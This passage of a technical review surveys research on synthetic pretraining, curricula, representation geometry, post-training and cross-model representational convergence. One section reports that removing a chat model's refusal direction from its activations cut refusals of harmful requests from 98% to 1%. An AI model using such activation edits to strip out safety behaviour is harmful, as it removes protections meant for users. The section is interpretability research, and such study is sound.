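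Training on removing duplicates lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points on average in Yamaguchi and colleagues' study, although Jiang and colleagues had found it to be one of the most useful tasks for web text. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the task only requires a record of which symbols have appeared, not where. This would explain why it did not help in their study, but not why it helped in the earlier one. The amount of data might be the reason. Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens, while 500 steps at Yamaguchi and colleagues' batch size come to about a billion, and training on that many might fit the weights too closely to one narrow task.

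### The October 2026 reassessment

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) asked whether the earlier studies had compared synthetic data with a good enough baseline. They began with a result on neural cellular automata, grids of symbols in which a small random network updates each cell from its neighbours. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) had reported that 164 million tokens from such grids improved later language modelling by up to 6% and worked better than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text.

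Stern and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and found that synthetic training improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then reduced the standard deviation of the initial word vectors from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model without synthetic training by 9.0%, and the difference between the two models disappeared. Training on the automata may therefore have helped partly by compensating for badly scaled starting weights.

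With starting weights tuned for every method, synthetic data still helped when the models had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. By 1 billion tokens, the benefit was within the variation between seeds. In these experiments, the synthetic phase was added to the normal training. Stern and colleagues also ran experiments with a fixed compute budget, where every step on synthetic data left less compute for text. In those, synthetic data never gave a lower loss on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text, training on them repeatedly worked better than using 1%, 5% or 10% of the compute for brackets, automata or a retrieval task.

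### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different baselines and amounts of training:

| Study | Largest models and amounts of text | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Up to 1.3 billion parameters and 10.5 billion tokens | Same text, no synthetic phase |
| Riazhskykh and colleagues | 0.9 billion parameters, 0.66 billion tokens | Same text, no synthetic phase |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens; 7 billion parameters, 75.5 billion tokens | Same text, no synthetic phase; in the shorter runs, also extra text instead |
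| Stern and colleagues | 0.88 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | Same total compute, all spent on text |

Extra compute cannot explain the whole disagreement. If 1% more compute saves 21 billion of 84 billion tokens, synthetic training should also give better results when total compute is fixed. The same reasoning applies to Jiang and colleagues' web-text result, where 2.1 million procedural tokens replaced almost 300 million tokens of text.

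The starting weights are a more likely reason. According to Stern and colleagues, earlier studies used only one way of setting them, which may have been worse for the models without synthetic training. Stern and colleagues also found that their text-only control did worse when they reset the optimiser between the two phases. The optimiser is the part of the training program that keeps running averages of past gradients. Yamaguchi and colleagues reset it for their control too, which may have put that model at a disadvantage. But the bracket-trained models also beat their model with no early phase, which had no reset.

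The studies also used different measures, with Yamaguchi and colleagues reporting gains on benchmarks and Stern and colleagues mainly measuring the loss on text. Stern and colleagues' largest models did not improve on a combined score from 22 benchmarks either, but they were much smaller than Yamaguchi and colleagues' models. If compute is estimated roughly as parameters times tokens, Yamaguchi and colleagues' longest runs with 3 and 7 billion parameters used about 7 and 12 times as much as Stern and colleagues' largest run. A fair test at that scale would need tuned starting weights and several seeds.

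So far, there is only weak evidence that synthetic pretraining saves compute in ordinary language modelling. Its ability to teach a reusable skill has stronger support, because some of that evidence does not depend on the language-modelling loss.

### Benefits that the language loss does not show

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, looked for such a skill with the stack task. All four had also worked on the study by Jiang and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication. They trained models with 135 and 360 million parameters on the stack task, then on ordinary text, and finally on questions whose answers require several steps. For example, answering where a film's director was born requires first identifying the director.

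The early training raised scores on one set of questions by up to 3.9 points out of 100. The gains came mostly on questions where each step depends on the one before, while scores on questions that compare two separate facts did not consistently improve. The loss on ordinary text did not improve, and it was slightly worse in the larger model.

A close variant of the task, with the same instructions, did not work. Each removal took out the oldest item instead of the newest, which turns the stack into a queue. If A and B are added, one item is removed and C is added, a stack contains A and C, while a queue contains B and C. Models trained on the queue had a similar loss on text but did worse on the questions than models with no early training. A general improvement in the starting weights would not easily explain why the stack task worked and the queue task did not.

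Weight sizes accounted for part of the benefit of stack training. Shinnick and colleagues gave small models random weights with the same mean and variance as the stack-trained weights, then tested the models on an artificial task that requires following links from one symbol to the next. These models learned somewhat better than models with ordinary random weights, but much worse than those with the intact stack-trained weights.

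When Stern and colleagues switched their models from synthetic data to text, the models immediately began to do worse on the synthetic data. The researchers take this as a sign that later training overwrites whatever the models had learned. Keeping some synthetic data in every batch prevented the decline but did not clearly improve the models' predictions of ordinary text.

In Shinnick and colleagues' experiments, early training on a stack task still helped after the models had trained on billions of tokens of text. The same training helped less when it came partway through the language phase, and gave no benefit on average when it came at the end. A model can evidently keep something useful from its early training without further training on that task. Shinnick and colleagues do not explain how the stack task changes the weights, so it is unclear what the models kept.

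### When earlier learning gets in the way

Early training can also leave a network with too simple a representation for its next task. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues had people and networks sort bugs into good and bad. Each bug had three features with two possible values each, such as round or double wings, making eight different bugs. A rule based on one feature correctly sorted six of them, and the other two were exceptions.

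Some learners followed a simple-to-complex curriculum, in which the share of exceptions rose from zero in the first of five blocks to half in the last. For learners without a curriculum, exceptions made up a quarter of every block.

Before this task, all learners practised on a different set of bugs. For one group, a single feature determined the answer. The other group learned an XOR rule, where the answer depends on the combination of two features, as it did for the earlier label for red circles and blue squares. For example, bugs with round wings were good if they had hearts on their bodies but bad if they had stripes, and the reverse was true for bugs with double wings. Both groups received feedback on every practice trial, so the experiment shows how an earlier task affects later learning, not how passive exposure affects it.

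The networks had one hidden layer of 32 units and small initial weights. After practice, the effective dimension of their hidden representations was 1.09 for the single-feature group and 2.93 for the XOR group. After single-feature practice, the irrelevant features stay weak, as colour did in the network that labelled shapes, so the representations of the eight bugs cluster around two points and the effective dimension is close to 1. The XOR rule involves four combinations of two features. If the network represents these as points equally far apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron, the effective dimension is 3.

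In the main task, the curriculum raised the networks' accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 percentage points after single-feature practice, but by only 1.8 points after XOR practice. Rubruck and colleagues argue that a network has trouble recovering a feature with almost no activity in the hidden layer, because that feature also has almost no gradient. On this view, the curriculum helps the network recover such features, and helps more after single-feature practice because there are more of them to recover.

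As a control, the researchers froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights and trained only the output weights. The effective dimension was then 3.36 in both groups, and the curriculum helped them about equally, by 11.1 and 11.3 points. The type of practice therefore affected how much the curriculum helped only when practice could change the hidden layer. Freezing the layer also prevents every other change in it, so this does not prove that effective dimension is the cause.

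The frozen networks also benefited more from the curriculum than the ordinary ones did, although their hidden layers had not lost any features, so the curriculum must also help in some other way. It may help by putting many exceptions at the end, just before the test. In an earlier experiment without practice on other bugs, Rubruck and colleagues added the same final block to every network's training, and the curriculum's benefit fell from 6.3 to 4.0 points.

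They also tested 1,027 people. The table shows how many had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the last block:

| Earlier practice | No curriculum | Simple-to-complex curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 41.7% | 78.8% |
| XOR | 51.4% | 73.4% |

Like the networks, people gained more from the curriculum after single-feature practice (p = 0.012). Averaged over both ways of teaching, the type of practice made no significant difference to their test accuracy (p = 0.57).

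Rubruck and colleagues could not measure the effective dimension of people's brain activity, so they used reaction times. People tend to respond more slowly when a feature they are paying attention to changes from one trial to the next. Participants who focused most strongly on the relevant feature by the end of single-feature practice later gained more from the curriculum (p = 0.015). This fits the explanation based on the networks, but people can ignore a feature that their brains still represent.

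## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change in a pretrained model

The language models most people use have had further training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token prediction on example answers to prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. Training then makes correct answers more likely.

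Yang and colleagues' reward-trained model started from random weights and learned an invented grammar, but RLVR starts from a network that may have been trained on trillions of tokens. It could create new representations or change how the network uses existing ones. One influential view is that post-training mostly selects among abilities the model gained in pretraining. Testing this view requires knowing something about the model's representations after pretraining.

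### Three phases of pretraining

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, examined saved versions of OLMo-2 and Pythia models from many points in their pretraining. The models had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. The researchers ran passages of web text through each version and took the last layer's representation of the final token. They then computed RankMe, which is similar to effective dimension but uses entropy:

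RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the total variance that lies along the i-th main direction. For network A, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, RankMe is 1.38, and for two equal shares it is 2. Their other measure is the exponent α of a power law, λᵢ ∝ i^(−α), fitted to the variances in order from largest to smallest. A larger α means that the variances shrink faster. If α is 1, the second direction has half the variance of the first, and if α is 2, it has a quarter. With four directions, RankMe would be 3.46 in the first case and 2.43 in the second.

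The training loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry changed direction twice:

| Phase | Geometry | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | RankMe falls quickly | Writes repetitive text that ignores the context |
| Entropy-seeking | RankMe rises two- to threefold, α falls | Reproduces the statistics of short phrases |
| Compression-seeking | RankMe falls, α rises | Answers many more factual questions |

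Li and colleagues measured how closely a model followed short phrases by comparing its predictions with counts from the training data. For each token, they found the longest stretch of preceding text that also occurred in the data and counted what came next there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, 89% of these stretches were at most five tokens long. The match between the Pythia models' predictions and the counts peaked late in the entropy-seeking phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose sharply at about the time the match stopped improving, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved through both later phases. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to use longer contexts during compression. The evidence is a correlation over time, and many other things about a model change as it trains.

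A model can also rely on many directions even when its representations are compressed. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten directions with the most variance in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, its accuracy on the science questions fell from 83.8% to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. As with the coloured shapes, the directions with the most variance were not the most useful.

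### Why representations expand and then contract

Li and colleagues attribute the phases to the skewed frequencies of tokens and to a hidden layer with far fewer units than the vocabulary has tokens. They reproduced the phases in a small linear network trained with the same kind of loss as a language model to sort inputs into classes, some much more common than others.

Common classes contribute most of the gradient, so the network separates them first. Its representations then expand as it becomes more confident about these classes. Rare classes begin to separate later, when the narrow layer has no unused directions left, so the network encodes much of the new information along directions that are already strong. In the theory, the strength σᵢ of a direction changes at the rate

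dσᵢ/dt = gᵢ σᵢ

where gᵢ depends on the network's remaining errors. If gᵢ were the same for every direction, the ratios between the strengths would not change, and neither would RankMe. In the simulation, the strongest direction grew faster than the other after about 200 steps, and RankMe fell.

In this network, the contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the hidden layer was about as wide as the number of classes, or when the researchers replaced the loss with squared error. The theory assumes linear layers and inputs that do not affect each other's learning, so it offers a possible mechanism for language models but does not show that they work this way.

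### Opposite changes in post-training

Li and colleagues then followed an eight-billion-parameter Llama model through SFT, DPO and finally RLVR. RankMe rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. The researchers compare DPO to SimCLR because DPO's loss can take the same form, with the preferred answer as the matching item and the rejected answer as the only non-matching one. Earlier work had found that such contrastive losses expand representations. But the three stages used different data, and RLVR began with representations that SFT and DPO had already expanded, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of each training method.

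Li and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller OLMo model from several points in its pretraining. They trained two versions from each point, each on a different set of conversations, and had another language model compare the versions' answers to questions that suited the second set. The version trained on the first set won 14% of comparisons after short pretraining and 9% after long pretraining. RankMe before fine-tuning had risen between those two points. They conclude that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. However, the experiment varied the length of pretraining, so it does not show that the expansion during SFT itself makes a model less robust.

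Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a Llama model had a higher pass@16 on competition mathematics than before, but a lower pass@256.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise a model's success rate when it gets few attempts at each problem and lower it when it gets many. Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each in 2% of its attempts. After RLVR, it solves the first in 60% of its attempts and never solves the second. The average chance of solving a problem at least once rises from 2% to 30% with one attempt and from 28% to 50% with 16, but falls from 99% to 50% with 256. The drop at 256 attempts is consistent with RLVR selecting among solutions the model could already find, making some more reliable and removing others, but it doesn't show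 what happened to the model's representations.

### Moving a probe to a later model

If post-training preserves a representation, a linear probe fitted to the base model should still work afterwards. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this with probes for harmful requests on four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled reasoning model trained by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

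The training prompts contrasted unsafe requests with safe ones that used the same alarming words, such as a request about killing a person and one about killing a computer process. In each model, Tsatsos computed a safety direction from the average representation of the safe prompts to that of the unsafe ones. The accuracy measure, AUC, is the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models.

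| | Distilled models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation of the safety direction | 30.5° to 35.1° | 17.1° to 33.6° |
| Change in AUC, same prompt collection | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.006 to +0.027 |
| Change in AUC, independent prompts | −0.015 to +0.042 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

A probe loses little when the direction between the two groups it separates rotates by 30°. If the direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the distance between the groups along the old direction is multiplied by cos θ, which is 0.87 for 30°. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.90 then falls only to 0.87. The probes in the distilled models did better than this calculation predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly fitted probe achieved, rather than 82% to 86%.

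Tsatsos tested transfer for only this property, although distillation rotated the directions for 38 unrelated labels, such as prompt length, by similar amounts. The harm probes also responded partly to how dangerous a request sounded. On the independent prompts, the probes on the base models flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that contained alarming language.

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also tried models trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone. These models' representations of the prompts had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. Tsatsos excluded them because a model that has barely changed cannot show whether a probe still works after a model changes, and for the same reason did not treat them as evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The measurement covered only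 the ends of the prompts, so it would have missed changes that appear while a model writes its answer.

### Truth and refusal before post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned and chat versions. They computed a truthfulness direction for each model from its average representations of true and false statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe built from the base model's direction classified statements in the chat model about as well as the chat model's own probe, with differences of at most 3.8 percentage points. Adding either model's direction to the chat model's activity was also about equally effective at changing its judgements between true and false.

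The researchers also copied the representations of factual statements between models. Those from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless requests in each version of the model. They then removed it from the chat model's activity during harmful requests, or added it during harmless ones:

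| Direction used in the chat model | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Chat model's own | 1% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned model's | 36% | 98% |
| Base model's | 95% | 8% |

Adding the base model's refusal direction to the base model raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, although the direction had little effect on the chat model. A refusal direction therefore existed before post-training, but the chat model used a different one. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work by Kissane and others, in which a chat model's refusal direction worked in its base model. If so, the base model could already refuse when that direction was active, and it had to learn during post-training when to activate it.

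The safety direction survived in Tsatsos's study, but the refusal direction did not survive in Du and colleagues' study. This is puzzling because both directions are differences between average representations of harmful and harmless requests, and both studies included Llama-3.1-8B. The procedures may explain part of the disagreement. Tsatsos compared the same layer in both models, using identical text. Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the direction that controlled refusal best, so their directions may come from different places in the two models. A model may also use different processes to detect a harmful request and to refuse it.

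### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In two further experiments, the researchers repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first training run and performed at least as well overall. The number of weights that change may still not be a simple test of whether post-training builds anything new.

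Much of this apparent stability comes from rounding. Models usually store weights in a format called BF16, which rounds away changes to a weight w smaller than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, this limit is about 0.00008, while a typical step of reinforcement learning changes a weight by about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up, but it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the BF16 value. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same.

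Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that Mukherjee and colleagues' counts are unreliable because the same tolerance was used for large and small weights. Using a corrected test on a newer set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Longer training seems to leave fewer weights unchanged. Three runs from one small reasoning model left 46% to 54% of its weights unchanged, while two versions from a project that trained the same model for over 3,000 steps left only 36% and 38%. That project also used more varied data, so the number of steps may not be the only reason.

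The pretrained weights partly determine which weights change in later training. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods. In one middle layer, the overlap between the sets of changed weights was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. When the researchers rotated some of the pretrained weights without changing the model's outputs, this shared pattern disappeared.

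Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread fairly evenly across layers, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found most of them in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes to almost every weight matrix were close to full rank, which means they could affect nearly every direction in a layer. Changing a small share of the weights can therefore change the representations broadly, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of what a model has learned.

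### Learning from one's own answers

A better reason to expect reinforcement learning to select among methods a model already uses is that it trains the model on its own answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 10% of its answers and by method B in 5%, and otherwise fails. Of the answer distributions that always succeed, the one closest to the original keeps the two-to-one ratio, with A in 67% of answers and B in 33%. SFT can instead teach the model a method C that it has never used, if all the example answers use C.

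Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether reinforcement learning keeps a model close to the original. They trained language models on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, then checked their performance on unrelated tasks. At similar performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. The best predictor of forgetting was KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers to the new task had moved from the original. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network. The share of weights that changed did not consistently predict forgetting.

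The training algorithm mattered less than the answers used for training. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train the image network on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's balance between learning and forgetting. SFT usually causes more forgetting, then, largely because its answers normally come from a source other than the network being trained.

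### Does post-training select or create?

Fine-tuning can give a new effect to a direction that pretraining produced. Reasoning models write out long solutions and often return to an earlier step, which researchers call backtracking. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found directions in distilled models that increase or reduce backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and the testing of examples. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a backtracking direction from a base model's activity. Adding it to the reasoning model caused backtracking about as reliably as adding a direction computed from the reasoning model itself, but neither direction caused backtracking in the base model.

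*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for selection. The researchers built a hybrid in which a base model writes the solution while a reasoning model trained from it processes the same text. Whenever the two models predict different next tokens, the researchers classify the reasoning model's activity into one of 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. They add a matching vector to the base model's activity to prompt that kind of step.

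The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closes. If the base model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, it closes 75% of the gap. On three sets of mathematics problems, hybrids based on four models trained by reinforcement learning closed about 76% of the gap on average, although the researchers changed the base model's activity at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. Hybrids based on four distilled models closed only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new steps.

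The hybrid still relies on the reasoning model to determine when each step is needed, which may be the hardest part of solving a problem. A small set of vectors may also reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning better than those of distillation simply because reinforcement learning changes a model less. But the low score for distilled models is hard to reconcile with the claim that post-training only selects from what the pretrained model already has. Du and colleagues' evidence for new representations of facts and a new refusal direction also counts against that claim.

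For reinforcement learning, the main challenge comes from longer runs. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after more than 3,000 training steps, their model solved some problems on which the original model had failed at every attempt. The original model may still have been able to solve them, because a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

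Selection can also produce abilities that the original model lacked in practice. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and the base model can already do each one but gets it right only 10% of the time. It would find the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, so reinforcement learning on that problem would almost never have a correct answer to reward. If training on easier problems first raised the success rate of each step to 80%, the model would solve the full problem in about 11% of its attempts.

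## Do different objectives lead to the same representation?

Changing a small network's objective usually changes its representation. Yang and colleagues' prediction and feedback models learned the same invented language, but the RSA similarity between their representations was only about 0.08. The objective may matter less in large models trained on broad data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" whatever their objective, training data or modality (the type of data, such as text or images).

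The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Here, pictures and texts are the shadows. Models that learn from enough of them would recover the same structure of the world whatever their objective, though the objective would affect how efficiently they do so. Huh and colleagues limit the claim to models that perform well on many tasks. A narrow system may do better with shortcuts, so Yang and colleagues' small models are not counterexamples.

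### Three reasons to expect convergence

The first reason Huh and colleagues give is that each additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to name the shape of a red circle can discard the colour, but one that has to name both must represent both. Pretraining can count as many tasks, because predicting the next word requires grammar in one sentence and geography in another.

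The second reason is that larger networks can come closer to the best representation for an objective, if there is one, while smaller networks may be unable to produce it and may settle on different approximations. Size makes the representations of networks with different objectives more similar only if those objectives have similar best representations. The objectives in the coloured shapes example don't, because reconstruction requires both colour and shape, while predicting the shape labels requires only shape, however large the network is.

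The third reason is that training favours simple solutions. A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but gradient descent and penalties on large weights steer it towards simpler ones. Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

Adding tasks determines which information a representation must contain, but not how that information is laid out. Networks A and B both encode colour and shape and could support any task that needs either, yet their CKA is only 0.22. They would converge only if training also favoured one relative emphasis on colour and shape, so the argument for convergence depends heavily on the third reason.

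### How pictures and sentences could produce one geometry

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world. It consists of a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, which no other event shares. A contrastive model learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. For the best such model, the dot product between the representations of a and b is, apart from a constant,

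log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Karkada and colleagues' measure of association between words compares the same probabilities.

In this world, the pictures of two events occur together exactly as often as the sentences describing them. A model trained on pictures and one trained on sentences therefore learn the same table of dot products, which determines all the distances between events. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues derived positions for colours from how often the colours occur together in photographs, and compared them with positions from language models. Both sets of positions resembled the way people perceive colours.

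Real captions do not meet the conditions of the proof. If captions mention only shape, a red circle and a blue circle have the same caption, and no text model can tell them apart. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the information shared by two kinds of data limits how similar their representations can become. In a preliminary test, language and vision models matched better when the captions were more detailed.

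### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues mainly compare representations by neighbour overlap. For each input, they find the k nearest other inputs in each of two representations and calculate the fraction of the k that appear in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs and ranges from 0 to 1.

The nearest neighbour of the red circle is the red square in network A, because colour dominates, and the blue circle in network B. The nearest neighbours of the other three pictures also differ between the networks, so the overlap is 0 for k = 1. For k = 2, the red circle's nearest neighbours are the red square and the blue circle in both networks, and the overlap is 1. The overlap expected by chance also depends on k. With n inputs, unrelated representations have an average overlap of k/(n − 1), which here is 1/3 for k = 1 and 2/3 for k = 2.

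Using this measure, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on more test tasks had more neighbours in common. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, with k = 10. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

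The highest overlap was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance, so the models clearly share something. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. The objective also affected the overlap. CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, overlapped more with language models than other vision models did, and fine-tuning them to classify photographs reduced that overlap.

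### What calibration changes

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić find that large models can also look more alike because of their width and depth rather than what they have learned.

The effect of width is easiest to see in an extreme case. If four inputs produce vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, all the distances between them are the same. If this is true in two networks, their CKA is 1, even if one matches the inputs up wrongly. Wider layers can spread inputs over more directions, which brings them closer to this situation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA for randomly matched inputs as

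√(d₁ d₂) / (n − 1)

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations. For the four vectors at right angles, both are 3, so the result is 1.

Gröger and colleagues estimate chance similarity by shuffling. They pair each picture with a randomly chosen caption, compute the score, and repeat this many times. The threshold is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled versions exceed. The calibrated score is then

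(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if this is negative. Suppose two pairs of models see 1,024 pictures and captions, and take the average of the shuffled scores as the threshold for simplicity:

| | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension of each model | 100 | 400 |
| CKA with the right captions | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Average CKA with shuffled captions | 0.10 | 0.39 |
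| Calibrated CKA | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level depends on k and n, not width.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Two models with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600. Gröger and colleagues therefore also select the best match in each shuffled version.

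Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

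Shi and colleagues dispute the claim about global similarity. Calibrating the maximum similarity across layers subtracts a threshold set by the layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, this calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they calibrated a middle layer or the last layer instead, the correlation kept its sign in all four families they tested. LLaMA-1 had only three sizes in this test, so its correlations are weak evidence about larger models.

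Neighbour overlap also depends on such choices. Huh and colleagues limit extreme activity values before comparing models. In the middle layers of another model family, BLOOMZ, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 between model size and neighbour overlap with this step and −0.92 without it. The trend with size is therefore less certain than the existence of some agreement.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

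In a set of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close to it. Two models may both pick a truck as a car's neighbour because the set has few other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still agree when closer neighbours are available. They searched much larger collections for neighbours of the same 1,024 pictures and captions, using the self-supervised vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

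| Size of collection | Overlap for k = 1 | Overlap for k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In the larger collection, the vision model might find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, and both are reasonable neighbours. An overlap of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is below one in a million here. When k stayed at 1% of the collection's size, the overlap remained stable as the collection grew, so the models still formed similar broad groups.

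Pairs of models of the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. These pairs included DINOv2 and the vision part of CLIP, which have different objectives. The collapse therefore does not happen to every pair of models, and a difference in objectives alone does not seem to cause it.

Shi and colleagues respond that a larger collection with a fixed k compares models at a finer scale, which explains at least part of the fall. They measured the fall on collections of 256 to 16,384 photographs. Converted to the effect of doubling the collection, their median slopes are:

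| Pair | Share of the overlap left after each doubling |
|---|---|
| The same language model from different random seeds | 99% |
| Two vision models | 86% |
| A vision model and a language model | 67% |
| Chance | 50% |

This fits Koepke and colleagues' conclusion better than the dispute suggests. Two identical representations would have an overlap of 1 at every scale. A fall in overlap at finer scales shows where the representations start to differ, which happens at a much coarser scale between vision and language models than between two vision models.

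Koepke and colleagues also checked whether stronger language models still match vision models better. They repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. When they measured strength by tests of scientific knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, the recent models' match with the vision model DINOv2 levelled off. When they used two measures closer to next-word prediction, the trend partly continued. Keeping the vision model fixed may limit how far the match can rise, but the match levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

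Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the remaining gap. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. The match between vision and language improved with longer captions but leveled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, CKA between vision and language was 83% to 92% of the CKA between two vision models, but RSA was only 51% to 58% of the corresponding value. When they kept only the three strongest directions of variation, RSA was 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the full representations.

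They conclude that vision and language models share coarse structure but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this less well because, relative to the agreement between two vision models, vision and language models agree about as well within categories as between them. For photographs of the same kind of object, the RSA score between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the score between two vision models. For the average positions of whole categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models.

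### What the objective changes among vision models

Vision and language models differ in data, architecture and objective, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the objective. That effect is easier to study among vision models, because many different objectives are used to train models on pictures. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues divided 64 vision models into three groups: self-supervised, trained with labels, and trained to match pictures with text.

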